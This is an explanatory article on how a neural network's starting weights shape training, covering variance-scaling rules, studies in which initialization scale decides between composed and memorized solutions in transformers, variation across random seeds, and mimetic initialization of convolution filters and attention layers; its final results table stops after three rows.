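# Structured weight initialization: shaping what neural networks learn through their starting weights

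## What are initial weights, and what does planting structure in them mean?

Structured weight initialization is the practice of giving a neural network's weights a deliberate pattern before training begins. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, the activation function. The weights hold what the network learns. Their starting values are usually drawn at random, but structured initialization uses a regularity copied from trained networks, the weights of a smaller model, or a circuit written by hand.

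Training then changes the weights by gradient descent, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe in its simplest form. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For every weight, the algorithm computes the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

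new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Here ε is the learning rate, a small number that the researcher picks. Training repeats this step on fresh examples, while the architecture, meaning the number of neurons and how they connect, stays fixed. The slope for each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so the starting weights affect the first step and, through it, every later one.

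### Why the starting weights are random

If every weight starts at the same value, the neurons in a layer compute identical outputs and receive identical gradients, so they stay identical however long training lasts. A layer of 256 such neurons can compute no more than a layer of one. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, demonstrates the problem on a layer of 16 neurons. The largest difference between two neurons' gradients was 0.00 with constant weights and between 0.09 and 0.21 with random ones. The solution is to make the neurons differ from the start, which researchers call symmetry breaking. Random draws are the easiest way to do this, but the same reasoning doesn't rule out differences that somebody has designed.

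The random weights also need the right scale. Suppose a neuron has n_in inputs, and its weights are drawn independently with mean 0 and variance τ². The mean square of its weighted sum is then n_in × τ² times the mean square of its inputs. The activation function ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the signal by n_in × τ² / 2, so the signal shrinks or grows through a deep network unless this factor is close to 1. The slopes that travel backwards through the network during training shrink or grow in the same way.

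With 256 inputs per neuron and a standard deviation of 0.01, the multiplier is 256 × 0.0001 / 2 = 0.0128. Over nine layers, the slopes' mean square shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size, so the early layers receive almost no training signal. Dive into Deep Learning reports training such a network, ten hidden layers deep, to sort pictures of clothing into ten categories. After ten passes through the data, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

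Variance scaling avoids this by choosing τ² so that the multiplier is close to 1. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked it out for activation functions that are nearly linear around zero, where no halving occurs. Keeping the forward signal steady requires n_in × τ² = 1, and keeping the backward slopes steady requires n_out × τ² = 1, where n_out is the number of neurons the layer feeds. Their compromise was

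τ² = 2 / (n_in + n_out).

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, restored the halving factor for ReLU and derived a weight variance of τ² = 2 / n_in. For 256 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.088, roughly nine times the value that failed. The textbook's ten-layer network reached 85% to 87% accuracy under this rule in four runs, each with different software, and 81% to 85% under Glorot and Bengio's rule.

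He and colleagues found that a 30-layer image classifier learned under their rule but stalled completely under the older one. At 22 layers both versions learned, and theirs began to improve sooner. The rule brought no visible gain in the final accuracy of these shallower networks, and on a 14-layer model the final error rates were 33.82% and 33.90%. The variance argument also describes the network only before the first training step. Later designs added normalization layers, which rescale the signal throughout training, and optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight. Trockman and Kolter (2026), in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, judge that these have made precise control of the starting scale somewhat less critical.

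Either rule fixes very little. A layer that connects 256 neurons to 256 others has 65,536 weights, and variance scaling sets only the variance of the distribution they are drawn from. The particular draw, the training data and the training algorithm determine what each neuron comes to detect, how the layers divide the work, and which of several workable procedures the network learns.

### The parts of a transformer

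Many of the experiments on planted structure use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, its embedding. Many transformers add a second embedding that marks the token's position. Each position then carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. A final matrix turns the last state of the stream into probabilities for the next token.

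*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds remains available to later layers unless a later layer removes it.

Layers of two types alternate along the stream. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: one weight matrix reads from the stream, an activation function acts on the result, and a second matrix writes back. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run side by side, each with four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_proj. (Many papers write W_O for the last.) The matrices do their work in pairs. For the vectors x_i and x_j at two positions, the head computes a score

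score(i, j) = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T / √k,

where k is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive shares that add up to 1. The head then takes x_j W_V W_proj for every position j it may read from, weights each by its share, and adds the total to the stream at position i.

The product W_Q W_K^T determines which positions a head attends to, and the product W_V W_proj determines what it outputs from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. If W_Q W_K^T is close to the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the score is roughly the dot product of the two vectors, so the head attends more to positions whose vectors resemble the one at the current position. If W_V W_proj is close to the identity, the head copies the vectors it attends to. If all four matrices are independent random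 draws with mean zero, both products are zero on average, so the head starts with no systematic preference in what it attends to or outputs.

### Four things to set in advance

A designer can set the overall scale or statistical pattern of a network's starting weights, use the weights to build in a working function, or choose where the network will encode a concept. Some of these choices commit the network to more than others.

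Scale is what Glorot's and He's rules control, and everybody sets it one way or another.

A statistical pattern is a relation among the weights that independent draws would lack, such as a correlation between W_Q and W_K. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) introduced mimetic initialization, which plants such patterns with a formula that imitates trained networks. A planted pattern gives the network a starting bias, but the network still needs training before it can do the task.

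Some initializations go further and plant a working function, so that the network, or part of it, already computes something useful before the first training step. The function may come from a smaller trained model, as in model growth, or from a circuit that a researcher wrote by hand. Starting from a smaller model is an older idea than transformers. He et al. recount that the VGG team at first could not train its deepest image classifiers from random weights, so it trained an eight-layer network and used that to initialize the deeper ones.

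Where a concept is stored is the least familiar of these choices. A network that tracks whether a noun is plural has to store that fact, typically along some direction in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no preferred directions, because rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. Two networks that behave identically can therefore store the same fact along different directions. Planting a location means choosing the direction before training, for instance by preparing the embeddings, while letting the network learn how to compute the fact and what to do with it.

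Real starting points often mix these. Weights from a fully trained model carry all of them, so it is hard to tell why those weights help. In Trockman and Kolter's summary, work on mimetic initialization splits the benefit into stored knowledge and a weight geometry that is easier to train from. If the split holds, a formula can provide part of the benefit without any earlier training.

### Planting, and what it is not

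Planting sets the weights once, before training. Training can then change every weight, and gradient descent can build on the planted structure, leave it unused or erase it. Planting differs in this way from some related techniques that can look similar in a methods section.

Freezing chosen weights excludes them from the updates, so their structure remains after training. The rest of the network may still learn to bypass it.

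Changing the architecture changes which functions a network can compute. Vision researchers have often built convolutions into transformers, which forces parts of the network to combine only neighbouring patches of an image. Trockman and Kolter contrast this with their own method, which keeps the architecture the same but starts the attention layers with a bias towards nearby patches. Unlike a convolution, this bias can disappear during training if another pattern fits the data better.

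A penalty during training acts on the weights at every step. Weight decay, the most common example, keeps pulling them towards zero. A planted structure has no such support after step zero, so the success of a penalty is poor evidence that planting would work. Experiments that plant a structure and also penalize departures from it test the combination of the two.

Planting is thus the weakest of these interventions. This makes it attractive because a wrong guess need not seriously harm the network, but it also means that anyone who plants a structure has to check whether it is still there after training.

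### Faster, or different?

People claim that well-chosen initial weights speed up training, so that the network reaches a given accuracy in fewer steps. They also claim that these weights determine the network's mechanism, meaning the internal procedure it uses to produce its answers. Both claims come up below, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

The simplest planted pattern in Trockman and Kolter's 2026 paper is a small constant added to every weight in the first matrix of each MLP layer, so that the weights no longer average zero. In small image classifiers of one design, this clearly raised accuracy when training lasted 10 or 20 passes through the data, but the advantage had tapered off by 50 passes. A larger vision transformer was still about half a percentage point more accurate after 100 passes. The result in the small classifiers suggests that the constant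 mainly sped up training, but accuracy curves can't show whether it also changed what the networks learned, because two networks with equal accuracy may have reached it by different procedures.

Networks that start from different random weights can reach similar accuracy in different ways. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. In most runs, the attention in layer 1 took on a specialized role. In one additional random start, layer 0 took on that role instead, and the network's accuracy was comparable, so test scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

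That is a single run, but Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small language models up to 50 times with the same architecture and data but a different random seed each time. For each attention head in one model, they found the head in the same layer of another model that distributed its attention most similarly, and scored the match on a scale where 1.0 is perfect. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The score covers only where heads attend, not what they output, so it may understate or overstate the difference in mechanism. By this measure, though, most of the variation was in the middle of the network. Weight decay also made heads considerably more alike across runs, so pressure during training can reduce the variation that random initial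 weights allow.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), however, compared four language models trained from different random seeds and found that their large-scale internal organization was very similar, differing mainly in how one feature developed. The two findings are compatible, because training could produce nearly the same broad layout from any seed while the division of labour among attention heads still varies. If training would produce an outcome anyway, planting structure in the initial weights can do little more than make it appear sooner.

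Variation between random starts shows that the mechanism can depend on the starting weights, but not that a designer can choose the mechanism by choosing the weights. The designer would also need to know which weights lead to which mechanism, and Stein and Raidl observe that there are very few principled guidelines for picking an initialization to get a desired learning behaviour. The claim about mechanism therefore needs a harder test than the claim about speed. It requires planting a particular structure, training the network with its weights free to change, and then inspecting the network to see whether it still contains and uses the structure.

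## Does the starting point change what a network learns?

The scale of the random weights is the easiest property of a starting point to vary, because it is a single number and the weights can otherwise stay random. Besides keeping signals steady, the scale affects which solution a transformer learns when the training data allow more than one.

### A task with two possible answers

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed a task that makes the difference visible. The input is a string of nine numbers. The tokens 1 to 4 are "anchors" that stand for operations: 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8. Every string contains two anchors in a row, and the number just before them is the key. The answer depends only on the key and the two anchors, and the other numbers are distractors.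 If the key is 23 and the anchors are 1 and 2, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

Four anchors make 16 ordered pairs. In the training data, 14 of them follow the rule. The pair (3, 4) has a deliberately wrong answer, the key minus 6, although the two operations together subtract 10. The pair (4, 3) never appears. Given (4, 3) and a key of 50, a network that has learned the separate operations will subtract 10 and give 40, while one that treats (4, 3) as the same as (3, 4) will subtract 6 and give 44. Both solutions fit the training data, so the test measures the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training favour one solution when several fit.

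Zhang and colleagues drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and

standard deviation = d^(−γ),

where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is the initialization rate. A larger γ means smaller weights. For d = 1024, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.031 and γ = 0.8 gives 0.0039, which is eight times smaller. The usual variance-scaling rules correspond to γ = 0.5, up to a constant factor. Because γ is an exponent, the gap between the two settings widens with the layer, and at 4,096 inputs it is about twelvefold.

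Small initial weights led to the composed answer, 40 in the example, while larger ones led to the symmetric answer, 44, with nearly 100% consistency in part of the range. In deep networks with still larger weights, accuracy fell below 90% even on new examples of pairs from the training data. The weight sizes at which the outcome changed depended on the network's depth. In the two-layer networks the researchers examined most closely, γ = 0.5 produced the symmetric solution and γ = 0.8 the composed one. A model with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, showed the same trend over a narrower range of γ.

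For each of three random seeds, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates and kept the best accuracy for each answer. Their map is therefore better evidence of which answer a given scale can produce than of how reliably a single run will produce it. Even with the scale fixed at γ = 0.5, raising the learning rate and the weight decay made the composed solution more common in a three-layer network.

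The two kinds of network also worked differently inside, though only the scale of their starting weights had been changed. In the symmetric solution, the first attention layer gathered both anchors at the last position, where (3, 4) and (4, 3) had nearly the same vector. The second layer then brought in the key. In the composed solution, the first layer copied the key to each anchor's position so that each anchor could act on it separately, and the second layer combined the results. Inputs with the same answer, such as 36 with anchors (3, 3) and 30 with anchors (2, 2), then had nearly parallel vectors. The vectors for such inputs were not nearly parallel in the symmetric network, which suggests that its last layer stored the answers case by case.

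### Lazy and rich training

A network with two weights shows why scale can matter in this way. Suppose its output is a × b × x and the right output is x, so training has to bring ab to 1. If training starts from a = 10 and b = 0, gradient descent with small steps moves b to about 0.1 and leaves a almost exactly at 10. If a stands for a feature that the network detects and b for how it uses that feature, the feature has barely changed. If training starts from a = b = 0.01 instead, both weights have to grow a hundredfold, so training changes both the feature and how the network uses it.

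Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. In a large network with large initial weights, small relative changes are enough to fit the data. The network then stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (slope of f at w₀) · (w − w₀).

The slopes at w₀ act as a fixed set of random features, and training only adjusts how much each one counts. In rich training the features also change, so this approximation fails.

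Rich training from small weights tends to find simple solutions first. In the two-weight example, the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth compounds. In a bigger network, the combinations of weights that match the strongest regularity in the data compound fastest, and they can fit much of the data while the others are still close to zero. Zhang and colleagues observed this order in the embeddings of their small-weight network. Variation along one dominant direction grew first, other directions followed as they were needed to fit the training data, and growth stopped once the network fitted it.

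In a related effect called condensation, many neurons in a layer line up along a few shared directions, so a layer with hundreds of neurons behaves as if it had only a few. In the small-weight networks, the weights that form the attention queries condensed, and the number tokens arranged themselves by numerical value in the embedding space. Neither happened with large weights. The composed solution is simpler in the sense that it needs fewer rules. It uses four operations (plus the one exception), whereas the symmetric solution needs ten separate mappings, one for each unordered pair. This kind of simplicity helps only if a few rules generated the data.

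In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) looked at which tasks a network learns first. They mixed ten "reasoning" anchors, which add their own value to the key, with ten "memory" anchors, for which every combination of key and anchors has a random answer. With γ = 0.3, a two-layer transformer learned both at nearly the same rate but did not improve on held-out reasoning pairs. With γ = 0.8, it learned the reasoning examples much faster than the memory examples, and its loss on the held-out pairs also fell.

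They explain this through the embeddings. At first, a network with tiny weights gives every possible answer almost the same probability, so the early gradient on a token's embedding depends mainly on how often each answer occurs in examples containing that token. An anchor that adds 20 appears with higher answers than one that adds 11, so their embeddings soon separate. The memory anchors all appear with much the same spread of random answers, so their embeddings stay alike and the network can't yet distinguish them. On this account, the advantage for reasoning depends on the reasoning anchors having different answer distributions, as well as on small weights.

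### Does the effect survive in larger models?

Zhang and colleagues also tried more realistic data, but compared small starting weights and strong weight decay with large starting weights and weak decay. On COGS, a test of turning sentences into formal representations of their meaning, both settings scored above 99% on familiar kinds of sentence with 20,000 training examples. Small weights with strong decay still did clearly better on unfamiliar combinations, though the comparison can't separate the effects of starting weights and decay. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025), an extension of the anchor study, includes the caveat that its analysis of mechanisms covers only synthetic data and smaller models.

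The same problem affects the first large pretraining runs. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.9 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and one with 2.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. With smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose by 4.6 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model's score rose from 21.8 to 40.2 and the larger model's from 52.8 to 63.8.

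These are large gains, but much of the improvement may come from weight decay, which was ten times stronger in the better models. In the 2.4-billion-parameter model, γ rose only from 0.5 to 0.58, because smaller starting weights made the loss spike during training. At a width of 2,048, that change cuts the standard deviation by a little under half. In smaller test models with the stronger decay, the weights also ended up at a similar overall size regardless of γ.

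In June 2026, Hang, Yao and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, comparing γ = 0.5 with γ = 1 directly. They trained four ordinary transformers, with 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights, on 36 billion tokens. The smaller starting weights lowered the validation loss (the prediction error on text outside the training set) in all four models, but the reduction shrank from about 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest.

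They traced the shrinkage to two parts of the standard architecture. One is a constant inside the normalization layers, which divide each vector by

√(mean square of its entries + ε).

The constant ε prevents division by zero and is commonly 10⁻⁵. At a width of 2,048, the embeddings start with a mean square of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ for γ = 0.5 and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for γ = 1. At γ = 1, ε is about forty times larger than the mean square, so the normalization layer no longer brings the signal to its normal size. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 at γ = 1 and 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

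The other obstacle is the attention sink, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Small initial weights made this worse. Adding a learned gate that can turn down each head's output lowered the loss by about 0.047 at γ = 1, compared with 0.004 at γ = 0.5. With both changes, the advantage of small initial weights persisted as the models grew, and Hang and colleagues estimate that it is equivalent to making the model about 79% larger. The same pattern held in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, at up to about 3 billion total weights.

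The initial weights can also be too small. At the start of training, the ratio of the layers' combined output to the embedding they add to scales roughly as d^(1−γ). At γ = 1 the two are of similar size. When γ is larger, the layers contribute so little that the network initially passes the embedding through almost unchanged, and the final loss got worse.

These results partly bear out the small-model findings. The weights in the γ = 1 models condensed early and spread out later, as the anchor experiments would suggest, and the improvement was concentrated on fairly difficult tokens that depend on context. But the gains weren't limited to reasoning benchmarks. After the two changes to the architecture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 2.7 to 7.6, while its score on TriviaQA, which mainly tests factual recall, rose from 8.8 to 13.0. A switch from memorizing to reasoning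 wouldn't by itself predict the TriviaQA gain, whereas better learning in general would explain both. The evidence that initialization scale changes the mechanism still comes only from the small models.

### When small weights make success less likely

The research above comes from overlapping groups of authors. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (May 2026), Ali tested a variant of their anchor task and reached a less favourable view of small weights. The variant has eight anchors, each of which applies its own fixed random permutation to 16 keys. A two-layer transformer trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of anchors and is then tested on composing the other 19.

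Ali expresses scale as a multiple of 1/√d, so a larger multiple means larger weights. Without weight decay, accuracy on the held-out pairs was between 0.13 and 0.17 at every scale, so small weights alone did not produce the composed solution. With well-placed weight decay and 12 seeds per scale, all 12 networks succeeded at 1.1/√d, with a mean accuracy of 0.97. At 0.5/√d, eight of the 12 exceeded 0.5 accuracy, and the other four stayed between 0.18 and 0.27.

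The smaller setting is not extreme, since at Ali's width of 64 it corresponds to γ ≈ 0.67 in Zhang and colleagues' formula, which is within the range they studied. According to Ali, composing operations requires two weight matrices to grow together, which takes longer when the weights start small, while scale hardly affects how fast a lookup table can form. The proof covers a simplified linear model.

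Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier experiments the anchors add and subtract, so each anchor has its own distribution of answers. Ali's anchors are random reshufflings, so every answer is equally common with every anchor. The early separation of embeddings that Yao and colleagues describe would then have no basis. If this is right, small weights favour composition when the operations create simple statistical differences between anchors, and can merely slow it down when they don't.

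Ali mainly studies timing. A critical window is a period of training when an intervention has a lasting effect that it doesn't have at other times. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out pairs over 20,000 training steps at 0.8 times 1/√d. Every run with weight decay received the same total amount of it.

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
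| 400 to 5,400 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All 20,000, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 |

So the same starting scale and the same amount of decay can lead to success or failure, depending on when the decay is applied. Ali concludes that decay in the first quarter of training does nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the third row, because the windows from 0 to 5,000 and from 400 to 5,400 share 4,600 steps. Either decay in the first few hundred steps does lasting harm, or the last few hundred steps of the later window matter a great deal, and the experiment doesn't show which.

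The sensitivity also does not extend to every setting. With four layers, the middle windows gave an average of only about 0.50, with large differences between seeds. On modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder), models trained with constant decay generalized after about 700 steps, while those with decay restricted to a window took about 3,500. On SCAN, a benchmark that tests whether models can use a known command in new combinations, no schedule produced any fully correct outputs.

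### Same scale, different seed

Ali's 12 runs at the smallest scale followed the same recipe, yet some succeeded and others failed. Ordinary testing can miss such differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

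They then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts give the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. On examples with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies. The ordinary training examples were evidently consistent with both the shortcut and a more grammatical approach, and different runs learned different mixtures of the two.

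All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT weights. They differed in the random weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that initialization alone caused the variation. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites other work on BERT in which both factors contributed, as well as evidence that language models can retain traces of their training seed.

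*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models by Juneja and colleagues. The models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Once a run settles in one basin, further training with small steps is unlikely to move it to the other.

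A smaller task is more useful for describing two different mechanisms in full. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. They found two algorithms. Both begin by placing each number a on a circle at the angle θ_a = 2πka/59, for some whole number k.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when working out the time three hours after ten o'clock. This requires multiplying coordinates, since

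cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite "slices" it is in. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily. The method is weak when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

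In the Pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer contains the factor |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the inputs are, whereas in the Clock algorithm it does not. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to define a measure that runs from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none). Their main Pizza network scored 0.17 and their main Clock network 0.85. They also report that small changes in initialization can lead to different algorithms on the same training data, but the contrast between these two networks is not an example of this, because their architectures differed. The Pizza network had constant attention, which can't multiply its inputs, and the Clock network had ordinary attention.

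Results are more mixed for language models trained from scratch. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions began nearly uniform, became sharply more alike, and then diverged. They later converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. The models agreed more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words.

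The seed often has little effect on how well a model learns grammar. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and nine out of ten gaps were at most 0.16. The gaps tended to be larger on phenomena that the models had learned less well. The seed seems to matter most where the data only weakly constrain what the model learns, as with BERT's swapped sentences and the missing anchor pair.

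Scale is therefore a coarse control. In favourable tasks it shifts a network between broad types of solution, such as composing operations or memorizing cases, and its effect depends on the architecture, the weight decay and the task. It can't select a particular circuit. When every weight in a layer is drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping two attention heads gives a starting point as likely as the original, so no choice of standard deviation can make one head more likely than the other to learn a given function. Assigning that function to a particular head in advance requires starting weights that differ systematically between the two heads.

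## How does initialization that imitates trained weights work?

Mimetic initialization copies regularities from trained weights, so it can create relations between weights, which changing only their scale can't do. The regularities are written as a formula, and applying it takes very little computing and no training data. Researchers have tried this on convolutions, attention layers, MLP layers and state space models (a kind of sequence model).

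### The forerunner: convolution filters

A convolution filter is a small square of weights, say 9 by 9, that slides across an image. At each location, the network multiplies the values under the square by the weights and adds up the results. The usual initialization draws all 81 weights independently. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, measured how the weights within a filter vary together after training. Neighbouring weights tended to have similar values, and the weights near the centre varied most. Filters were concentrated at the centre in early layers and more spread out in later ones.

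At first they drew new filters from a normal distribution with the measured covariances, which worked better than drawing each weight independently. The covariances could also come from a network of a different width. For filters larger than 3 by 3, covariances from a 32-channel network initialized a 256-channel network better than covariances from another 256-channel network did. This suggests the useful part of the pattern is fairly generic.

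They then replaced the measurements with a formula. Let p and q be two positions in the filter, measured from its centre, and let z(p) = exp(−|p|² / 2σ), a bump that equals 1 at the centre and falls away from it. The covariance of the two weights is

cov(p, q) = ½ [(z(p) + z(q)) × z(p − q) − z(p) × z(q)].

The factor z(p − q) makes nearby weights similar, and z(p) + z(q) concentrates the variation at the centre. The subtracted term reproduces a negative component that appears in trained filters. A final correction turns the result into a valid covariance matrix. The width σ grows with depth. In one setting for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, σ rises from 0.15 in the first layer to 0.9 in the last. With these values, the formula gives a weight next to the centre 7% of the centre's variance in the first layer and 82% in the last.

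After 50 passes through ImageNet, this initialization raised the accuracy of a 32-layer classifier from 65.0% to 68.8%. A 12-layer version gained only 0.4 points, and a small network of another design lost about 2 points. Two networks trained for 150 passes gained 0.2 and 0.1 points.

Freezing the filters gives a more informative test of what the pattern does. In a wider 32-layer classifier, Trockman and colleagues kept the filters at their initial values and trained everything else. Accuracy was 64.9% with independent draws and 73.1% with the formula. When the filters started from independent draws and were trained too, accuracy reached only 72.2%. The formula's filters were therefore useful without any training, and did more than give gradient descent an easier place to start.

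### The two diagonals

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Trockman and Kolter looked at the attention weights of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, after training on ImageNet. In many heads, the product W_Q W_K^T, which determines where the head attends, had clearly positive numbers on its diagonal. The product W_V W_proj, which determines what the head outputs, tended to have negative numbers on its diagonal. Both diagonals were much less prominent in a ViT-Tiny trained only on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny images in ten categories.

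Their initialization aims for the same two patterns:

W_Q W_K^T ≈ α₁Z₁ + β₁I

W_V W_proj ≈ α₂Z₂ − β₂I

Here I is the identity matrix, and Z₁ and Z₂ are random matrices whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. The β values set the strength of the diagonal, and the α values set the strength of the noise. After a search on CIFAR-10, Trockman and Kolter chose α₁ = β₁ = 0.7 and α₂ = β₂ = 0.4 for images.

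ViT-Tiny has d = 192, so the entries of Z₁ have a standard deviation of 1/√192 ≈ 0.072. Multiplying by 0.7 gives off-diagonal noise of about 0.05, much smaller than the diagonal value of 0.7. The noise is still substantial in total, because the squares of the 191 off-diagonal entries in a row add up to about 0.49, the same as the square of the diagonal entry.

The network stores W_Q and W_K separately, so the next step is to split the target into two factors. The singular value decomposition writes any square matrix as UΣV^T. U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers in decreasing order. A head of width k has room for only the first k of these, which gives

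W_Q = U_k Σ_k^½ and W_K = V_k Σ_k^½,

where the subscript means "keep the first k". Multiplying W_Q by W_K^T gives the closest possible match to the target for a head of that width. With three heads, k is 64, so the head drops two-thirds of the components, and the diagonal of the actual product is weaker than 0.7. The value and projection matrices of all the heads together are d wide, so they need no truncation: W_V = UΣ^½ and W_proj = Σ^½V^T, using the decomposition of the second target. (The factoring equations printed in the paper swap the two targets, so anyone implementing the method should follow the definitions above.)

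Using the same random matrix for W_Q and W_K is a simpler way to get a positive diagonal. Trockman and Kolter preferred the decomposition because it lets them set the diagonal and the noise independently. Each head gets its own noise but the same α and β, so the method doesn't assign specific roles to individual heads.

### How the pattern directs attention

Suppose the vector at position i is x_i + p_i, where x_i holds the content of the patch and p_i is its position embedding. Before softmax, the attention score for positions i and j is

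(x_i + p_i)(α₁Z₁ + β₁I)(x_j + p_j)^T / √k.

The noise Z₁ averages to zero. If the contents of different patches are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the products that involve x also average to zero, except when a patch meets itself. Over all pairs of positions, the expected scores are then

β₁(d I + PP^T) / √k,

where the rows of P are the position embeddings. The first term raises each patch's attention to itself. The second makes attention follow the similarity between position embeddings. Trockman and Kolter used sinusoidal embeddings, which are built from sines and cosines of the position at many frequencies, so nearby positions have similar vectors. An untrained head therefore starts by attending to its own patch and, to a lesser degree, to the patches around it. This calculation ignores the truncation to k dimensions.

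Ablations on CIFAR-10 support this account. The full method scored 91.38%. Replacing the sinusoidal position embeddings with random ones lowered accuracy to 88.70%. Keeping the sinusoidal embeddings but using ordinary attention weights gave 87.39%, so the embeddings alone don't explain the gain. Roughly doubling the size of the position embeddings added about half a point.

The negative diagonal is harder to explain. If each patch attends mostly to itself, an attention layer changes its vector x to roughly

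x + x(α₂Z₂ − β₂I) = (1 − β₂)x + α₂xZ₂.

With β₂ = 0.4, the layer keeps 60% of the old vector and adds a random mixture of its entries. Trockman and Kolter replaced the planted W_V and W_proj with two other ways of rescaling the layers. The better one reached 89.90%, so rescaling is at most part of the explanation. They also suggest that the minus sign helps the network detect edges. Attention shares are always positive, so a head can subtract a patch's surroundings from it only if the minus sign comes from W_V W_proj. Making the diagonal positive lowered accuracy to 89.65%, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it.

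The two patterns work best together. Planting only the query-key pattern (W_Q and W_K) gave 89.17%, and planting only the W_V and W_proj pattern gave 87.23%. By these figures, the query-key pattern matters more, but the paper's text gives the opposite ranking.

### The gain depends on the training recipe

Trockman and Kolter report these main results. The first three rows are accuracies, and the last is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token, so lower is better.

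| Task | Passes through the data | Usual start | Mimetic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny with 3 heads | 100 | 86.07% | 90.78% |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny, ResNet-style recipe | 150 | 67.80% | 71.92% |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny, DeiT recipe | 300 | 72.08% | 72.65% |
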